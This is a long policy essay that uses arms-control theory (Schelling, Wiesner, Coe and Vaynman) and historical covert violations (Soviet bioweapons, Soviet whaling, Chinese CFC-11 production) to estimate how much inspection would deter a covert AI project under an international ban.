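Nuclear strategists, who were already debating the danger of hidden weapons in 1960, found that a hidden stock of a given size matters more as the legal stocks shrink, so inspection has to improve as disarmament goes on. A state that secretly keeps weapons after everyone else has given theirs up might leave the others unable to resist. This is closer to the danger of a covert AI project than cheating in a cartel is, because a firm that cheats takes business from its rivals but leaves them able to compete.

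### Ten hidden warheads

In an open arms race, each side's additions partly cancel the other's. If two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each and both build ten more, they are still equal. Under a disarmament agreement, the other state doesn't match a secret addition because it doesn't know about it, and how much the addition matters depends on how many warheads remain.

As an illustration, suppose two states declare the same number of warheads and one hides ten more. The cheating state then fires all its warheads at its rival's, spreading its shots evenly, and each shot has a one in two chance of destroying its target.

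| Warheads each side declares | Cheat's total | Cheat's advantage | Rival's average survivors without the hidden ten | Rival's average survivors with the hidden ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 1.01 to 1 | 500 | 497.5 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 to 1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 to 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 10 | Rival has none | 0 | 0 |

If each side declares 1,000 warheads, the cheat's ten hidden ones make almost no difference. If each side declares 20, the hidden ten still destroy an average of 2.5 extra warheads, but that is a quarter of those that would otherwise have survived. The cheat still has only about a one in 18,000 chance of destroying all 20, so it should expect several to land on its own cities. If each side declares two, the cheat can fire six shots at each of the rival's warheads and has a 97% chance of destroying both. If the rival has none, the cheat can threaten it without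 fear of retaliation.

Ten hidden warheads therefore add little to T, the payoff from cheating alone, when both sides keep 20, but they add a great deal when both sides keep none.

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) imagines a state that feels safe as long as its opponent has less than twice as many missiles. Both sides can stop at a modest number if each knows what the other has, but if neither knows, each may keep building for fear of falling behind. The same rule sets a minimum size for a legal arsenal, because each side needs more missiles than its opponent could hide. If both sides keep N missiles and one might hide H more, its advantage is (N + H)/N, which stays below two only if N is larger than H.

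### Why inspection must tighten

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for, which might take fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, they proposed no "ultimate goal" and thought arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same aims. By that standard, a world without weapons is worth seeking only if it is safer than a world with a few.

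Schelling had already given a reason for doubt in his 1960 essay. He argued that if cheating matters more when both sides have few weapons, an arms race that begins from a low level could turn out worse than one that begins from a high level. He thought Americans had reacted so calmly to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, because both sides had too many weapons for any single achievement to upset the balance.

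Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the American president on science, linked inspection to force size in an essay in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of Daedalus. Each side's legal force has to be large enough for some of it to survive an attack by the other side's legal and hidden missiles together. Better inspection leaves a cheat fewer places to hide missiles, so both sides can safely keep smaller legal forces. An agreement that bans missiles altogether needs more assurance about a small hidden force than one that leaves large forces in place.

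In Wiesner's example, each side keeps 200 well-protected missiles. He estimated that an attacker would need 1,000 to have a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. The attacker would therefore have to hide 800 missiles on top of its legal 200, which even fairly lax inspections could detect. Wiesner warned that such estimates depend heavily on the missiles' accuracy.

Inspectors also need to find only one of the hidden missiles to expose a violation. If they had a 5% chance of finding each one, they would have a 40% chance of exposing a cheat that hid ten and a 99% chance if it hid 100. A limit in the hundreds is therefore easier to police than a total ban, because only a large violation of the limit is worthwhile and inspectors are more likely to detect it. Under a total ban, a small violation can be worthwhile too.

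Nuclear material was harder to account for than missiles. Wiesner reported that physical evidence of past production left an uncertainty equal to 50 to 500 large weapons. He worried less about new production, which he thought could secretly supply only a very few bombs a year. Until there was considerable confidence in inspection, he wanted each side to keep a small nuclear force, perhaps 100 to 400 large weapons at first. Schelling's two-to-one rule gives a similar answer, since a state would have to keep more weapons than the 50 to 500 its opponent might have hidden.

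Western governments at the time wanted an international force in place before national forces disappeared, because they feared that a violator could build a dangerous nuclear force before the others could rebuild theirs. The Soviet Union replied that the others would discover a large secret force in time, and that great powers would keep an agreement they preferred to an arms race. The second argument depends on R, the payoff when everyone complies, being higher than P, the payoff when everyone defects. It leaves out T, the payoff that tempts a covert defector.

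### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling thought that states would still have to deter one another after giving up their weapons, because they would still know how to make them. He made this argument in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009).

In the later essay, Schelling considers what it means to "have" the bomb. He compares a disarmed state to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. What matters is how many weapons the state could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a state that had built them before might need only weeks. Schelling also thought that governments could keep some bomb material hidden from inspectors, because enough plutonium for one weapon would fit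 in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. He argued that a responsible government would do this and would have to assume that others had done the same.

If a major war seemed likely, each government would hurry to rearm before its rivals. The first to succeed could bomb the others' nuclear facilities, or threaten to attack unless they let its agents in to dismantle them. "Whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt," Schelling concluded. The one peaceful way out he saw was for the rivals to agree to rearm together, each up to a small deterrent force, while the disarmament inspectors checked the numbers.

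In this scenario, each government keeps material and rushes to rearm because it expects the others to, a motive experimenters call fear. None of them has to want domination. A ban that everyone obeys in peacetime could therefore collapse in a crisis, even if no party would have cheated for gain.

Müller (2017) objects in *Icon off the mark* that Schelling imagines a world without the weapons but assumes the rest of world politics stays the same. Governments that thought a major war likely would never go down to zero, but would stop at 50, 100 or several hundred warheads. Müller expects states to reach zero only by small steps, each of which leaves them feeling at least as safe as before. Along the way, they would settle disputes and give inspectors more authority than any have today.

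Müller also thinks an arsenal would be harder to hide than Schelling supposed. Any government would guard its bomb material against thieves, and inspectors could look for the guards and fences. They could also look for the many experts who would have to practise rebuilding the weapons.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a guest post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bollfrass (2009) argues that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. If so, only two states pose this danger, but they are also the two that others would find hardest to punish. The leading enforcers in most proposals for an AI ban would be in the same position.

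Bollfrass doubts that a few warheads would bring dominance. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but he follows the writer Ward Wilson in arguing that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when its forces had surrounded the Confederate armies. Bollfrass adds that the powers in a disarmed world would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

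But the state in Schelling's story does not have to defeat an army, because it uses its first few weapons against the places where its rival could rearm, or as a threat. The Civil War is poor evidence that such a threat would fail. A better reply to Schelling is that a cheat with a handful of warheads might face several large conventional armies at once.

Both critics expect that states on good enough terms to disarm would not fear one another much afterwards. But *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, whereas a technical problem stays solved. An AI ban might not even start from good relations, since rivals could agree to one out of shared alarm while their other disputes continued.

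### When inspection is itself a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states usually refuse to let inspectors look everywhere for hidden weapons. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons also learn where a state's bases are and how well it can defend them. An agreement works only if inspection reveals enough to expose cheating but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

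In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. During each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The effort costs k, and success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught. S is what the two sides gain from the agreement compared with having none, and it is the most that the cheat can lose if the agreement ends. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

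[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S = 10, k = 1 and λ = 0.1. If success is worth G = 30, the watching state needs an 11% chance of detecting the effort in each period. If success is worth 90, it needs a 78% chance. The necessary chance also rises with speed, from 11% to 38% if G is 30 and λ doubles to 0.2. Coe and Vaynman conclude, as Wiesner did, that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 nuclear weapons, because successful cheating changes the balance of power more.

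They also prove that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always find an agreement that both preferred to an arms race, however quickly a cheat could gain a decisive new weapon. With good enough inspection, the other side would know of the violation at once and could respond just as well as if there had been no agreement. By this account, fear of cheating cannot explain by itself why arms control is rare, and the danger that comes with inspection has to be part of the explanation.

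President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal shows how the same information can both reassure a country and help it plan an attack. The plan would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's countries, which would have eased American fears of a surprise attack. But as SIPRI recounts, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about targets. The flights would have supplied that information, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

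Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could easily count. The powers reached no agreement on aircraft or land forces, because a state could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Inspectors could have checked for this, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

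During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed to one in the later SALT I talks, after satellites had made it easier for each to count the other's missiles. A ban on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987 after devising narrower inspections. These included the use of a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

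A state that has stopped its forbidden work can still behave like a cheat if it has reason to fear the inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the security service that guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

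The contrast between warships and aircraft is strong evidence, because the same governments faced both choices in the same years. In other cases it is harder to tell whether governments feared inspection or just did not want an agreement. SIPRI reports that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known the demand was unlikely to succeed. Some of the failures that the trade-off seems to explain may therefore have had simpler causes. But officials had less reason to pretend in the internal British documents from the 1920s and 1930s that Coe and Vaynman quote.

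### What carries over to AI

A nuclear warhead is dangerous as soon as it exists, but a small stock of AI chips may need years to produce anything decisive. Overlooking a few hundred chips is therefore a much smaller failure for an inspector than overlooking ten warheads. But the chips become more dangerous if a covert project finds more efficient algorithms. Wiesner took some comfort in the fact that a state has to test a new weapon and then produce it in quantity, which gives others time to notice. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer can copy a finished model at once and needs only enough chips to run the copies.

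Different kinds of AI ban correspond roughly to different levels of disarmament. Plan A is like Wiesner's agreement, in which each side keeps a legal force large enough to outweigh whatever the other might hide. The covert project in Plan A has 0.25% of the world's chips, the same proportion as ten hidden warheads to about 4,000 declared ones. A halt that leaves the chips in place is closer to Schelling's disarmed world, where states have no weapons but could soon make some. A shutdown that removes the chips is closer to zero, and compliers might then need a decade to rebuild.

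Even in the first two cases, legal chips protect compliers less well than legal warheads would. A warhead that survives an attack can still be used to retaliate, so its owner does not need to detect the cheating in advance. Idle chips help only if their owner learns of the secret project early enough to catch up. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their proof that the agreement does not slow the response to a violation, which is false if compliers have dismantled their chips.

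A country can also have nuclear weapons without using them. Schelling counted some eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and he credited a powerful taboo. A covert AI project, by contrast, has to run its AI to develop it, so its owner could lose control of the AI before deciding to threaten anyone. A taboo against using superintelligence as a weapon would not prevent that. Those complying with the ban therefore have reason to stop the project before it is finished.

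The conflict between reassurance and security probably applies to AI too. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most intrusive when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and they contrast warships with cyber weapons. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a warship, but a forbidden training run inside a legal one is more like a cyber weapon, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Such inspection could expose commercial or military secrets, or show a rival how to sabotage the site. The risk is lower where civilian firms own the data centres and the armed forces do not depend on them.

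A stricter ban could make inspection less intrusive. Coe and Vaynman note that between the wars, the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and spies alone might have been enough to check compliance, but everyone would have had to do without cars and lorries. Similarly, if a ban removed all advanced AI chips, inspectors would only have to look for chips, not check what they were computing. People would lose the legal uses of AI, and anyone with chips that inspectors missed would face no competitors with legal ones.

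## What have secret violators of widely observed bans gained?

Theory predicts that a covert defector gains most when nearly everyone else complies. Three exposed violations show what some defectors gained in practice. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. It also killed about 177,000 more whales than it reported. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China made or used large amounts of a chemical that the world had agreed to stop producing. The whalers and the factories profited from others' restraint, but no violator gained lasting power over those who complied. All three violations went on for years before anyone proved them.

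### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or keep biological weapons. More than 100 states had joined by the late 1980s, and most appear to have complied, although the convention has no inspection system. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Soviet Union and the United States dropped both. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

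The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme. It grew to occupy 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a history of the programme, puts the number of people involved at 65,000. At least seven factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

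In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials voiced their suspicions the following year, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no inspector had the right to visit the site.

Proof came in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme, while Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

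Exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not lead to full inspection. Russia promised in 1992 to give access to its military laboratories, but talks on the details ended in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed in 2014. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Russia went back to denying that the programme had ever existed. The United States and Britain did not restart their own programmes, and American and European aid helped convert the Soviet programme's civilian sites to legitimate work.

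The biological weapons seem to have brought the Soviet Union no strategic advantage. Its bombers could have used them against Europe or China, but could have reached only Alaska in the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. An attack on Europe would also have risked nuclear retaliation, because the Americans had given up their biological weapons but kept their nuclear ones. And the programme could not deter or coerce anyone while it stayed secret.

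The summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) concludes that the research "added nothing to the country's security" despite its enormous cost. That is a fair conclusion about decades without a major war, but the weapons might have mattered more in one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom Soviet leaders meant to attack, or when.

Working alone did not give the Soviet Union much of a technical lead either. Nearly every line of its research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet scientists tried throughout this period to make germs deadlier through genetic engineering, but in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains.

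Fear of a secret American programme may have been part of the Soviet motive. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false reports that the United States still had one. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought these reports might have led the Soviet Union to make much more anthrax. But after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the convention. If both judgements are right, the mistaken belief that the United States was cheating made the violation bigger but did not cause it.

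### Soviet whaling

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and the Soviet Union began breaking it in 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compare the catches the Soviet Union reported with those in formerly secret records.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
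| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Overall, the reports left out a third of the whales killed. They overstated the catch of fin whales, which were usually legal to hunt, probably to account for oil and meat from protected species.

Soviet humpback whaling is the clearest case of a cheat profiting from others' restraint. The International Whaling Commission limited the Antarctic humpback catch from 1949 and cut the season to three days in 1952. Soviet fleets then found large groups of humpbacks and killed about 25,000 in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961. So few were left that whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. The Soviet Union had also ruined its own hunting grounds, and in 1962 its scientists reported that the stocks were "almost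 completely wiped out".

The Soviet state's earnings from whaling are hard to estimate. By one estimate, producing whale oil cost the state 2.4 times as much as buying it. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject this figure because it relies on the false catch reports and on prices outside the Soviet Union. Internal accounts suggest that the large fleets made a profit until the end of the 1960s, although crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest of the whale overboard.

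Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* argues that the slaughter lacked the economic logic of most environmental crime. But the crews had a financial incentive. They earned a 25% bonus for meeting their production target and 60% for beating it by a fifth, and some fleets could not meet their targets with legal whales alone.

The commission required every fleet to carry a national inspector. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that the ministry that ran the Soviet whaling industry also employed the inspectors on its ships. In a 1967 report, two inspectors described their main task as helping the fleet meet its targets and reducing violations. Inspectors also helped remove illegally caught whales from the records before the ministry sent those records abroad.

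Some inspectors objected. In 1968, one cabled Moscow because the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing protected bowhead whales, but the hunt went on for two weeks before the ministry stopped it. The inspector's report for that season lists 869 illegally killed whales and 91 fines. Twenty-one people paid an average of 73 roubles each, about a month's bonus for an average whaler who met the target.

Other countries had reason to be suspicious. Scientists advising the commission in the early 1960s ignored most of the Soviet data because the figures made no sense. Soviet fleets also returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Still, no government formally accused the Soviet Union at the commission. Norway feared that an accusation would drive the Soviets out of the convention, and the rules provided only for countries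 to report their own violations.

At meetings in Norway in 1960, whalers and officials suspected that the Soviet Union kept voting for strict limits because it ignored the whaling convention and valued it only for "imposing restrictions on their competitors". The Soviet Union had indeed been falsifying its catch figures while calling for lower limits.

But in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union had four large fleets in the Antarctic, it switched to opposing the commission's cuts to the total catch. A cheat that wanted only to restrain its rivals would have welcomed those cuts. The Soviet Union may have opposed them because it found it increasingly difficult to explain why it needed four fleets to catch a small legal quota.

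Norway first proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union and others delayed them until 1972. According to a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, 60% of the whales killed by the country's Antarctic fleets were illegal. Large-scale cheating stopped when the observers came aboard, but some falsification continued. Some of the observers, who came from Japan, may have ignored it because Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

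The public learned of the whole campaign only in November 1993, when Yeltsin's adviser Alexey Yablokov described it at a scientific conference. That was 45 years after it began and six years after the last Soviet whaling fleet stopped work.

The whaling convention was a weaker test of widespread compliance than its membership suggests. Its members often set limits above those their scientists recommended, and Japanese coastal stations also falsified their catch reports. Soviet officials told their scientists and whalers that every other country was cheating, so another fleet would kill any whale they spared.

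### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, which every country has joined, required the world to stop producing it by 2010. Emissions should then have fallen steadily as old foam released what was left. But *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions averaged about 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, 13,000 tonnes more than the 2002 to 2012 average.

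Atmospheric scientists discovered the violation without inspecting any factories, when they noticed that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than before and that the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown. Measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped them trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Emissions there rose by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 60% (±40 percentage points) of the global increase. Few regions have monitoring stations close enough for this method, so the source of the rest is uncertain.

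Emissions understate the violation because most of the CFC-11 used in foam stays there for years. *CFC-11*, published by UNEP's secretariat for the ozone treaties, estimates undisclosed production between 2007 and 2019 at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. World production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Scientists first reported the rise in emissions in 2018, eight years after the ban took full effect.

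The main motive was to save money. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, obtained evidence that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. Some told investigators that it was cheaper and made better foam, according to IIR's *Illegal production and use of CFC-11 in China*. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concludes that using CFC-11 was common across the industry. The 18 companies were not a random sample, but EIA calculated that use on the scale they described could explain most of the unexpected emissions.

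How other firms' compliance affects a foam maker's profit depends on competition. Suppose a panel costs 110 to make with a legal chemical and 100 with CFC-11. If nearly every firm complies, the price stays near 110, and a cheat makes an extra 10 on each panel. If nearly every firm cheats, the price falls to about 100, and a firm that complies loses 10 on each panel. Compliance by others raises the payoff to cheating from 0 to 10, but in both cases a firm makes 10 more by cheating than by complying. If EIA is right about how common cheating was, many Chinese firms probably cheated to avoid losing sales to other cheats.

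The violation shrank quickly after scientists exposed it. China tightened its controls, and University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that it closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) puts eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by up to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Scientists discovered the violation early enough to prevent most of the possible damage, because the harm built up gradually and the violators had gained no means of resisting.

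### Complying when cheating would pay

Many parties comply with rules even when they seem to gain by cheating. In the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s, regulators seldom inspected polluting firms and rarely punished those they caught, and the fines were small compared with the cost of compliance. Most firms seemed to comply anyway. The economist Winston Harrington described this puzzle, now known as the Harrington paradox, in 1988. It contradicts Gary Becker's theory of rational crime, which predicts that a firm will comply only if the expected fines exceed what it would save by violating.

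Harrington's explanation was that regulators concentrate on firms with bad records. Suppose complying costs a firm 10 a year and regulators keep a watch list. A firm that violates the rules while off the list pays no fine, but has a one in five chance each year of being put on it. A firm on the list pays an average of 8 a year in fines if it keeps violating, and has a one in ten chance each year of getting off if it complies.

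A firm that always violates eventually stays on the list permanently and pays an expected 8 a year in fines. A firm that complies only while on the list spends about ten years on it for every five years off it, at an average cost of 6.7 a year. Complying two-thirds of the time is therefore cheaper than never complying, even though the expected fine of 8 is less than the cost of compliance.

Other economists suggest that firms report their own violations in return for lenient treatment, or that managers care about the environment and their own self-image. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle questioned whether there is a paradox. Inspections in Norway in 2001 found no serious violations, but about 80% of firms had committed minor ones. Regulators inspected rarely and punished minor violations lightly, but the penalties for serious ones were severe. On this evidence, firms behaved much as Becker's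 theory predicts.

Both explanations offer the parties to an AI ban only limited reassurance. A watch list influences firms that expect regulators to be able to inspect and punish them again, but a covert defector hopes to gain a lead that puts it beyond punishment. The Norwegian results suggest that minor cheating could be common even if severe penalties prevented serious violations. But if compliance depends partly on conscience or reputation, some governments may keep to a ban they could profit from breaking.

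Evidence from the international bans is mixed. The United States and Britain gave up biological weapons without inspectors to enforce the ban. But both had nuclear weapons and may have seen little use for biological ones, so they may have had little temptation to cheat. Foam makers outside China could presumably also have saved money by using CFC-11, but UNEP reports no similar rise in emissions from other monitored regions. This is better evidence of restraint, though national laws and the small number of monitoring stations may partly explain the lack of a similar rise.

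### Violations that nobody has found

Historians can study only the violations that somebody exposed. If ten parties secretly broke a ban and each had a 30% chance of exposure, historians would learn of three on average, and they could not tell from those three cases how many others there had been.

The known cases were probably easier to discover than the unknown ones. Large violations that last for decades involve many people who may talk, and CFC-11 leaves a trace in the air. Two of the three cases came from one state, and its collapse helped expose them. Much of what researchers know about the whaling comes from Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who secretly kept more than 57,000 catch records that the rules required him to destroy. Similar programmes in states that survived, or where nobody kept the records, may still be secret.

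It is less clear whether the missing cases would make cheating look more profitable. Some violators may have gained from cheating without being caught, while others may have wasted their money and quietly given up. But if a secret violation had given a state open dominance over its rivals, it would be hard to miss, and history contains no clear example. The missing cases could therefore change estimates of how often parties cheat and how much they gain, but they are unlikely to include a decisive lead that anyone has used.

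### Small prizes and long secrets

None of the three violators was competing for a decisive lead. The whalers and foam makers gained a little more with each whale or tonne, and countries that obeyed the ban on biological weapons could still rely on nuclear deterrence if they discovered the violation. These cases therefore can't show how strongly a government would be tempted by a secret project that might give it power over everyone else.

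These cases are more informative about how long a secret can last. The biological weapons programme involved tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for 14 years under the convention before a defector gave proof of it. The whaling stayed officially secret for 45 years. A covert AI project under Plan A might need about 18 years. A violation can evidently stay hidden that long if nobody has the right to inspect it, or if the inspectors work for the violator.

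## How much monitoring would make secret cheating unprofitable?

Inspectors can deter secret cheating without catching every violation. They only have to catch cheating often enough, and early enough, that a party expects to do better by complying.

Suppose inspectors have a probability π of discovering a secret project in time. The other parties then restart their own work, and the cheat gets P, the payoff when everyone defects. If nobody discovers the project in time, the cheat gets T. Cheating is therefore worth πP + (1 − π)T on average, and complying is worth R, so complying pays if

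π ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the same as in the condition for cartels, but the chance of detection takes the place of patience.

With Gan's illustrative payoffs for a two-country pause (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6), the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half the control unless only one country races. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual compliance, for example, is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

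Other payoffs give very different thresholds. The table also includes the contest example from earlier sections, with two parties, V = L = 12, D = 24 and c = 2.

| Example | T | R | P | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's pause | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Contest, no chance of losing control | 10 | 0 | −2 | 83% |
| Contest, 10% chance | 6.4 | 0 | −4.4 | 59% |
| Contest, 20% chance | 2.8 | 0 | −6.8 | 29% |
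| Contest, 30% chance | −0.8 | 0 | −9.2 | None |

At Gan's threshold of a 32% chance of detection, a party that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. That chance is enough to make a party with these payoffs comply, but it gives the others little protection from a party that wants control more. If T were 5 instead of 3.2, the threshold would be about 63%, and a 32% chance of detection would not deter that party.

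### How long inspectors have

Gan works out how long a secret project would take in order to turn a chance of detection into a rate of inspection. In Gan's scenario, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop, and then the follower secretly starts again.

The follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes and less remains to copy, while the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

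ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ = 0.133 and u = 3.9, this comes to about 12 months.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart at once, so the window is the full 12 months.

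In the model, discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. Over a window of w months, inspectors find the project with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance of finding it within 12 months requires an m of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

The follower in this example uses its whole national programme. A small hidden project would be much slower. The covert project in Plan A would take 18 years by an earlier section's rough estimate, and over that time a 2% chance of discovery each year would reach the same 32% threshold. Inspectors therefore have the least time to catch a state that misuses its large, known data centres, but they would be watching those sites most closely.

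### Whether compliers would respond

Discovery deters a cheat only if the other side would respond. In Gan's example, a complier that learns of a secret project can restart and get P = 1.0 or keep waiting and get S = 0.6. It prefers to restart, so its threat to do so is credible.

Even perfect monitoring won't deter cheating if racing is too dangerous for the leader to respond that way. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race, but the scenario behind the model implies 80% for a race that starts at the beginning of the pause. At 80%, the leader would keep waiting even after discovering cheating, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear inspectors. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months.

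The danger of AI discourages cheating, but it also makes compliers less willing to respond to a cheater by racing to develop AI themselves. Their reluctance matters most when the cheater fears AI less than they do.

### What compliers would pay

No country will spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's example, each country gains R − P = 1.5 from the agreement, and monitoring that makes m discoveries a month costs each one 27m. They will therefore pay for at most 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. Even then, a breakout that began on the first day of the pause would succeed about half the time.

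The window shrinks during the pause because the countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. The leader stays just as far ahead in capability, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff to complying after paying for monitoring |
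|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

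Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation ends sooner if the leader is slow to restart, at month 14.8 if it needs one month and at month 10.9 if it needs two. Computing power that doubles every three months also brings the end forward to month 10.9. A ban that stopped the growth in computing power would keep the window from shrinking.

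Inspectors can meet a fixed deadline and still find a violation too late. Suppose an agreement requires them to find any violation within a year. A project that starts in month 12 overtakes the leader in 8.6 months, so finding it after ten months would be too late.

More chips also make the inspectors' count harder. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, they have to account for 99.75% of the world's chips if there are 200 million, but 99.975% if there are two billion.

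### Rivals of similar strength

In the main example, the leader has a comfortable margin because the follower has far less computing power and depends on copying. Gan also considers more evenly matched rivals, with the same monitoring cost.

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
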